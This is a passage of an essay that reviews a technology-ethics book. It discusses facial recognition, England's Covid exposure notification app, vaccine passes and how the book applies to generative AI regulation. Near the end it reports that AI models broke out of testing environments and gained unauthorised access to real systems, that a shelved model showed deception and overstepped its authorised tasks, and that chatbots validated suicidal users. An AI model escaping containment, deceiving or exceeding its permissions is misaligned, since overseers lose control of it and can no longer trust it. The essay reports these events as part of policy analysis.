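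Hare's complaint about the law has held up better than the lawsuit. In March 2024 she published "Facial recognition endangers us all without a clear legal basis" in Computer Weekly. In November 2026 the Home Office conceded that the existing rules form a "vast patchwork system" and promised a specific law, compulsory independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Two weeks later Parliament still had no bill. William Webster, the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked what "necessity and proportionality" would mean in practice and whether the watchdog would have enough money.

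The European Union has stricter rules. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited companies from building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, as Clearview does. The Act also prohibits police from using live identification in public places, except to find victims, prevent a specific serious threat such as a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and the member state must have passed a law that allows it. These restrictions don't cover verification. Scanning a shopping street for everyone on a general watchlist, as the Met does, would be hard to fit into the exceptions.

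### Being scanned

Aesthetics, in Hare's broad sense, covers how it feels to have a technology used on you. Most people in Croydon presumably didn't notice the scan and so couldn't object to it, which is part of the problem. Thompson, by contrast, has said that officers asked for his fingerprints and let him go only after he showed them a copy of his passport.

His story also bears on Hare's concern about distrust. A low error rate doesn't reassure people who fear what police will do with a correct match, and Louise Casey's official review found in 2023 that the Met was institutionally racist.

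It is hard to say whether facial recognition is ethically good or bad because it has so many uses. Its benefits include the Croydon arrests, some of which were of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. The Home Office also implies that the cameras caused a 10.5% fall in local crime, but that figure compares one year with the next, with no comparison to a similar area without cameras. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Some people will regard the other 79 stops as good supervision, and others as harassment of people who were obeying the rules.

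Hare doesn't think consent can settle such cases. "The consent model is broken," she told Oversharing, adding that some things should not be allowed. This position is firmer than the one she takes in Chapter 2 and resembles the EU's approach.

### How an exposure notification app works

In Chapter 4, Hare goes through England's pandemic tools one by one. As Harkness reports, she objects to the name "contact tracing app" because the apps were anonymous and didn't help officials trace anyone. She prefers "exposure notification app". The version that England and Wales launched in September 2020 used a system built by Apple and Google, and it worked like this:

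1. Each phone generates a random key every day and uses it to produce short codes that change every few minutes. It broadcasts the codes over Bluetooth.
2. Phones nearby record the codes they receive, along with the time and signal strength. These records stay on the phone.
3. A user who tests positive can agree to upload their own recent daily keys to a central server.
4. Every phone regularly downloads the uploaded keys, works out which codes they would have produced, and looks for those codes in its own records.
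5. If it finds a match, the phone estimates the risk from how long the contact lasted and how close it probably was. Above a threshold, it warns its owner.

The server receives keys from infected people but never the list of phones they were near. Each contact's own phone does the matching, so health officials can't learn who met whom.

The British government first wanted a central design, in which infected users would upload the codes their phones had received and a government server would match them to other users. Officials could then have studied how the virus spread. But Apple restricted how apps could use Bluetooth in the background, and in trials the government's first app detected only 4% of iPhones. Apple and Google offered better Bluetooth access to apps that did the matching on the phone. The government abandoned its design in June 2020 and adopted their system.

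### What the NHS app achieved

Hare's verdict on England's digital tools is mild. In her talk, she said that England had tried something quite big and got some things right and others wrong, which she considered learning rather than failure. She said people still had to decide whether such tools belong in plans for the next pandemic.

The evidence was thin when Hare finished the book. Her bibliography includes a February 2021 statistical analysis by researchers who had helped develop the app, and a sceptical review of such apps by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Many people also believed that an app would fail without very high uptake. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Test, trace, track* cited an estimate that about 60% of the public would have to use an app for it to contribute significantly.

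The NHS COVID-19 app seems to have worked even though only about 28% of people in England and Wales used it regularly in its first months. In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, Chris Wymant and colleagues (2021) estimated in two ways how many cases it had prevented by the end of December 2020. They first used a model. The app had sent about 1.7 million notifications, and around 6% of the people notified went on to test positive. With assumptions about how many people stayed at home and how many further infections each would have caused, the model gave an estimate of 284,000 cases prevented, with a plausible range of 108,000 to 450,000. They then compared neighbouring areas with similar populations but different uptake, which gave an estimate of 594,000, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000.

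Michelle Kendall and colleagues (2023) extended the modelling to September 2021 in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales throughout its first year*. They estimated that the app's notifications had prevented about one million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital admissions and 9,600 deaths.

Both studies have weaknesses. The modelling depends on how well people obeyed a notification, which nobody could observe because the app was anonymous. In the comparison of areas, the app's apparent effect could be due to caution, since careful people are more likely both to install it and to stay at home. Several of the researchers had advised on the app's development. But the two methods have different flaws and both suggest a large benefit, so it is hard to believe that the app did nothing.

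It is also unclear whether the money and attention would have achieved more elsewhere. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Answers in the App Store?* (2023) found inadequate evidence on how contact tracing apps compared with non-digital measures, particularly manual contact tracing. The institute also points out that people without suitable phones or digital skills couldn't use the apps, so the apps may not have helped some of the people who most needed them. In July 2021 the app sent so many notifications, nearly 700,000 in one week, that employers complained of staff shortages and some users deleted it.

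### Check-ins and passports

The NHS app also let people check in to pubs and restaurants by scanning a QR code on a poster, and the phone kept a private diary of these venues. If officials linked an outbreak to a venue, they published its code and the relevant times, and each phone checked its diary for a match. Kendall's estimate covers only the Bluetooth notifications, so it isn't evidence that check-ins prevented anything.

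Immunity passports, an idea from early 2020, would have let people who had recovered from Covid carry proof and return to normal life. Scientists didn't yet know how long protection lasted, and a passport would have rewarded people for catching the virus. The later Covid passes revived part of the idea. Kennedy and Giubilini note on an Oxford ethics blog that these passes accepted vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test.

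England required a Covid pass at nightclubs and large events for about six weeks from December 2021. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that such schemes helped much, because vaccinated people were not considerably less likely to pass on the virus. The schemes may have helped by encouraging vaccination instead. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer found in 2022 that compulsory certificates had raised vaccination in countries where uptake was below average, such as France and Italy, but had little effect where it was already high. A government could defend passports on those grounds, but it would then have to admit that it was pressuring people to get vaccinated, which is a different argument from keeping nightclubs safe.

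### "No match for power"

Harkness thinks the pandemic exposed the limits of technology ethics, which she calls "no match for power". Governments might have had good public health reasons to know who was infecting whom, but Apple and Google settled the matter without public debate when they decided what their phones would do. Ethicists then warned that vaccine passports would be divisive, discriminatory and intrusive, but the government funded eight pilot schemes anyway. Even a well-designed app couldn't help people who couldn't get a quick test or afford to stay at home. Dido Harding, who ran England's test and trace programme, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2025 that spending more of the budget on isolation support would probably have saved lives.

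Hare could reply that the app strongly supports the claim in her title. A decision about where phones should match codes shifted power from elected governments to Apple and Google, and Chatham House, a London policy institute, treats the app's history as a case study in that shift. The companies used this power again in April 2021, when they blocked, on privacy grounds, an NHS update that would have asked infected users to upload their venue diaries.

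Hare could also dispute that ethics lost. Spiked's *How privacy activists sold our sovereignty* (2021) is hostile to the Apple and Google design, but describes it as the outcome that many privacy campaigners had fought for. Harkness had written in *Back-up plan*, in June 2020, that the decentralised design was better for privacy. Two years later, she objects to who made the decision, not to the result. But this defence helps Hare little, since the campaigners' argument prevailed because two very powerful companies agreed with it, and they could have disagreed.

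Hare's other case study gives her a better reply, because the history of facial recognition supports her claim that ethical principles achieve little without liability. A court ruling forced British police to rewrite their policies in 2020, and continued pressure from campaigners and commissioners has now led to a promise of legislation. Ethical objections can restrain power when people can take them to court, although in this case the process has taken more than six years and the law doesn't yet exist.

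### How much the six questions contributed

Chapter 4 does not use the six questions, and there is little sign that it is weaker without them, which suggests that Hare's analysis does not depend mainly on the framework. Taylor finds the framework the most useful part of the book, but neither she nor Harkness complains that the pandemic chapter lacks it. Hare's correction of the name "contact tracing app" is just the kind of point that her metaphysical question should produce, and she reached it without using that question as a heading.

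Hare's bibliography suggests that the reporting mattered more than the philosophy. For a BBC programme on facial recognition in 2018, she interviewed a Metropolitan Police detective superintendent, the then biometrics commissioner and a campaigner on biometrics in schools. For one on vaccine passports, she spoke to an immunologist and a health psychologist. She could not have learned from philosophy how often a camera picks out the wrong person. The philosophical questions help to sort such facts and make it harder to write about accuracy while forgetting power, but a good journalist covering facial recognition would probably have raised most of the same points.

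The questions might have been more useful to the people who launched the NHS app. If they had asked how anyone would learn whether it worked, they might have introduced it in some randomly chosen areas a few weeks before others. Researchers could then have compared the two groups of areas without having to guess how much cautious people had skewed the results.

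## How well the book applies to generative AI

ChatGPT appeared nine months after Hare's book, so the book doesn't discuss generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code). Tarran wrote in April 2023 that time had only made the book more relevant. But Hare told SuperDataScience in October 2025 that the book was "now like a historical artifact", with nothing on generative AI or the environment and only a cursory treatment of AI in general.

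These verdicts are compatible, because Tarran thought the questions Hare raised about face recognition and pandemic apps had become urgent, while Hare was listing subjects the book leaves out. She too thinks some of its questions still apply. The book opens with Twitter's ban on Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol, and she said people were still arguing over who may silence whom, though with the political sides reversed. She and her publisher have discussed adding a chapter on what has changed, but she thinks it is too soon.

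The book's omission of the environment is the more awkward gap. Hare attributes it to the pandemic, as she wrote the book locked down in her flat. But her six questions are meant to suit any technology, and none of them obviously leads a reader to ask how much electricity or water it uses. The metaphysics question might, if the reader counted a chatbot's data centre as part of the chatbot. In the 2025 interview Hare did treat data centres as part of AI, though she didn't mention the framework. She said that Britain's old electricity grid was not fit for the government's AI plans, and asked where the data centres would go, what would power them and whether the country would have blackouts.

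### Six questions for a chatbot

A chatbot has no single job, which makes it a harder test of the six questions than a camera that matches faces.

The question "What is this technology?" has practical consequences in Britain, where a regulator's powers depend on the answer. In January 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating the platform X after reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual deepfakes of real people, including minors. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom warned that the law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots that produce such images. The Online Safety Act mainly covers services on which people share or search for content, so Ofcom can act more easily when an image appears on a social network than when a separate chatbot makes it for one person.

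Hare told the SuperDataScience podcast that AI leaves people unsure whether what they are seeing is real, and announced "the metaphysics part of the show". Her book's chapter headings would place that problem under epistemology.

A useful example for epistemology proper is how outsiders learned what Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was supposed to value. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that in late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got the model to reproduce a long document describing its core values. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training and published the full text in January 2026. Before that, customers could read only a set of principles from 2023.

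Logic helps in interpreting a model's test scores. Google researchers found that telling a model to "take a deep breath" can improve its performance in mathematics, according to Platformer's *The scientific case for being nice to your chatbot*. If a few words can change the result, a high score doesn't show that the model will answer equally well when a user phrases the same question differently.

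The question about power also has a specific answer: a private company decides what kind of relationship its chatbot should have with a teenager, and can change the rules in its next update. In August 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave, and clarified which "relational interactions" with teenagers are appropriate, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The journalist Karen Hao goes further in Green European Journal's *Toppling the AI Empire*, comparing AI companies to empires because of the economic and political power they gather to build the technology.

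Aesthetics, in Hare's broad sense, applies well to generative AI because it covers problems that no test of factual accuracy would reveal. Fortune reported in February 2026 that some ChatGPT users, panicked about losing an older model called GPT-4o, were building their own versions of it. A month later, C2D3's *Latest News*, from a research centre at Cambridge, announced the first systematic study of how generative AI toys affect young children. The toys could misread children's emotions and struggled with kinds of play that matter for development.

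Of the book's six questions, only the ethical one restates the problem. In March 2026 Fortune covered research on chatbots that were "constantly validating everything", even when the user was suicidal. Nobody needs a framework to see that this is bad. The question of whether a chatbot is good or bad as a whole has no useful answer, because the same system may feed one person's delusion and help another write a letter to their landlord. The other five questions are worth asking because they replace the ethical question with smaller ones that people can investigate.

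### Published values and unchosen behaviour

Pitt looked for a builder's values in the drawings for a bridge and found only a number for its height. He would find a chatbot developer's values more easily, because some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values Anthropic intends Claude to have and write that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec its "formal framework for model behavior".

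According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses its document to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. Roughly, the company trains the model on artificial texts that reflect the document, and then on comparisons between possible answers, so that answers closer to the document become more likely. Pitt could still say that the values are in Anthropic's text and the model is only numbers. But the company changed those numbers to make the model act on the values, and they affect what every user gets, which is better evidence for Hare's title than anything in her first chapter.

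Developers don't fully control how their generative AI models behave. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Anthropic replaced its earlier guidelines partly because they didn't carry over well to situations they hadn't described. Askell and colleagues accept that Claude may still fall short of the new document. Some of the unplanned behaviour is harmless. Platformer reports that models often do better work when users encourage them, which presumably no engineer intended.

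In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* had earlier reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

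Hare argues that designers are responsible for a technology because they make choices about it, but nobody at OpenAI chose to make the model deceptive. Her argument can therefore apply here only to the choices about how to train the model, what to test for, and whether to release it. OpenAI held the model back. If it had released the model knowing the test results, it would have been responsible for that decision, even though it never wanted the model to deceive.

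Foreseeability therefore works better than choice as the basis for responsibility. British law already leans that way. The law firm Hausfeld, in *Grok and Deepfakes*, expects regulators to ask whether a platform identified risks in advance and whether its design contributed to foreseeable harm. Under that standard, it doesn't matter whether anyone at X wanted Grok to undress people in images. Wyatt's *Hostility by design* (2026) distinguishes objects made hostile on purpose, such as anti-homeless benches, from objects that become dangerous through neglect. A deceptive model fits neither description well, since it can be dangerous as soon as its developers finish it, however careful they were.

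Behaviour that designers did not choose also weakens one sense of "not neutral", that a technology carries its designers' values, because the behaviour does not reflect those values. But it strengthens another sense, that a technology can have a moral character of its own. A model that tends to deceive, whoever is using it, is a clearer example of this than any phone or harvester. Hare's examples never quite established this stronger claim, and it does not follow from the premise that design involves choices.

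### Whether a chatbot is a fork

Hare argues that the law should usually regulate how people use a tool, such as a fork, rather than the tool itself, with exceptions such as nuclear technology. She asked Tarran where AI fits but didn't answer the question herself.

The rule assumes that a person decides how the technology is used. If someone uses a chatbot to defraud a pensioner, the law against fraud applies, and the rule works. It works less well for the models that broke out of their tests, because no user had told them to do harm and there was nobody to charge with misusing them. It also works poorly when a harm is too large to deal with afterwards, which is why governments control plutonium before anyone misuses it. Ball (2026), in *The dangerous myth of 'neutral' technology*, argues more generally that calling a technology "dual use" subtly implies that it is neutral and that the choice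 between good and bad is left to us.

The British government plans to ban "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people, but Burton notes in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* that it was unclear whether the ban would cover multi-purpose systems like Grok. The public would lose very little from a ban on tools that do nothing else. Grok can make the same pictures but can also summarise a newspaper, so banning it would go too far. A law against making the pictures, however, takes effect only once there is a victim. The obvious remedy is to require the company to block that use, which means regulating how the tool is designed.

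When Hare defended regulation to SuperDataScience, she cited safety standards for aircraft and babies' car seats, which regulate the product. OpenAI prefers comparisons with seatbelts, speed limits and driving licences, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). A country can have all three kinds of rule, with seatbelts changing the car, speed limits restricting its use and licences testing the driver.

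The European Union's AI Act regulates both particular uses of AI, for example by limiting police face recognition, and general-purpose models. Hare told Tarran that the draft Act didn't specifically cover systems like ChatGPT. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later. California and New York regulate the largest developers. The table draws on The Paypers' November 2026 account of the two state laws.

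| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (from August 2025) | Providers of such models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data; for the most powerful, also testing, risk reduction and security | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 (from January 2026) | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for those with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and protection for whistleblowers | 15 days |
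| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework | 72 hours |

The EU goes furthest, since it requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The two American laws mostly require companies to disclose information. None of the three requires a company to get a government's permission before releasing a model, as an operator must before starting a nuclear reactor. A bill in the US Senate, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer. A general-purpose model currently falls somewhere between Hare's two categories, because the law largely lets its maker decide whether to release it, as long as the maker publishes its procedure for deciding.

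### Lawsuits, regulators and new laws

In 2023 Hare expected more from regulators' existing powers and lawsuits than from new legislation. She told Tarran that companies happily pay lobbyists to weaken laws, and that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) thought it could already pursue AI companies for misleading claims. She was "weirdly more optimistic about landmark legal cases". Claimants would have to demonstrate harm. Discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, might force companies to open up their datasets.

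Hare's leading example was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal. He had been the whistleblower. He dropped the claim in 2024 without going to court. In 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a similar case brought by the radio host Mark Walters.

The copyright suits have been much more successful. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times. The case also revealed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, the kind of disclosure Hare hoped discovery would produce. But the judge had already found that training a model on books could be fair use, so Anthropic paid for how it got the books, and the ruling left other companies free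 to train on books they had bought.

Chatbots' behaviour is now also leading to lawsuits. In May 2026, Fortune reported that Pennsylvania had sued Character.AI after a chatbot allegedly told a state investigator that it was a "doctor of psychiatry" licensed there. Pennsylvania doesn't need a law about AI to bring that case, since states have long restricted who may claim to be a doctor.

Hare was right about the FTC, though it took three years. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and was reportedly asking about safety incidents and safeguards. So far it has demanded documents and testimony but hasn't ordered a remedy. In Britain, Ofcom's existing powers look stronger on paper. Fortune (2026) reported that a court could order internet providers to block X. X introduced limits on manipulated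 images after the scandal broke.

Hare told the Carnegie Council in late 2023 to expect very little from the United States. Congress has passed little legislation, as she predicted, but the states passed new laws sooner than she suggested. Her point about lobbying has also held up. Fortune reported in May 2026 that technology billionaires had persuaded President Trump to back off an executive order on AI.

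The California and New York laws mostly fail the test Hare gave the Carnegie Council, which was whether a measure would let her sue someone, because enforcement is largely up to the state. But that test understates the laws' value. Once a company has to publish its safety framework, a regulator can compare what it promised with what it did, and the FTC already pursues companies for breaking promises to the public. Existing powers and new laws may therefore achieve more together than Hare's preference for existing powers suggests.

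### A grain of salt

In 2023, Hare was calm about the risk of an AI catastrophe. She told Tarran that she didn't believe the hype, and compared the fuss over ChatGPT to earlier crazes for blockchain and NFTs. She took that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research "with a grain of salt", partly because Elon Musk signed it and then quickly announced a rival to OpenAI. She made an exception for Stuart Russell, whom she called a serious thinker and not an alarmist. By the end of the year she was asking, "Existential risk for whom?" and talking about schoolgirls whose photographs people had turned into deepfake pornography.

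The comparison with NFTs has aged badly, but the worry about deepfakes was prescient, as the Grok scandal showed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, unexpectedly supports Hare's suspicion of the loudest warnings. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. The linguist Emily Bender thinks AI companies are now doing something similar. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she describes their warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

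A sales motive doesn't explain every warning, though. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. According to TechSpot, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In November, Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely.

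Sincere fear is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is, and Hubinger's 10% estimate is a personal judgement. The escapes from test environments and the shelved model are stronger evidence because they happened. They show that developers have trouble controlling what they build, which was easier to dismiss as science fiction in 2023, though they don't show that extinction is likely.

Hare's calm is also hard to reconcile with her guiding question, because minimising harm means counting unlikely harms as well as likely ones. If the chance of AI killing everyone were 0.1%, a hundredth of Hubinger's figure, the expected toll among 8 billion people would still be 8 million deaths. Such calculations are easy to abuse, since a small invented probability of a big enough disaster will justify almost anything. But *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* reaches a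 similar policy without them. Newport doesn't believe in superintelligence, yet still wants outsiders to intervene because the companies run reckless experiments in pursuit of it.

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, had said in an interview that AI might get out of control. To Hare, he sounded as if he hoped somebody would do something about it, and she told Tarran that Pichai himself might. She admitted that he had a reason not to, because a company that waits may lose its market to one that doesn't. OpenAI faced the same pressure when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, within about two months.
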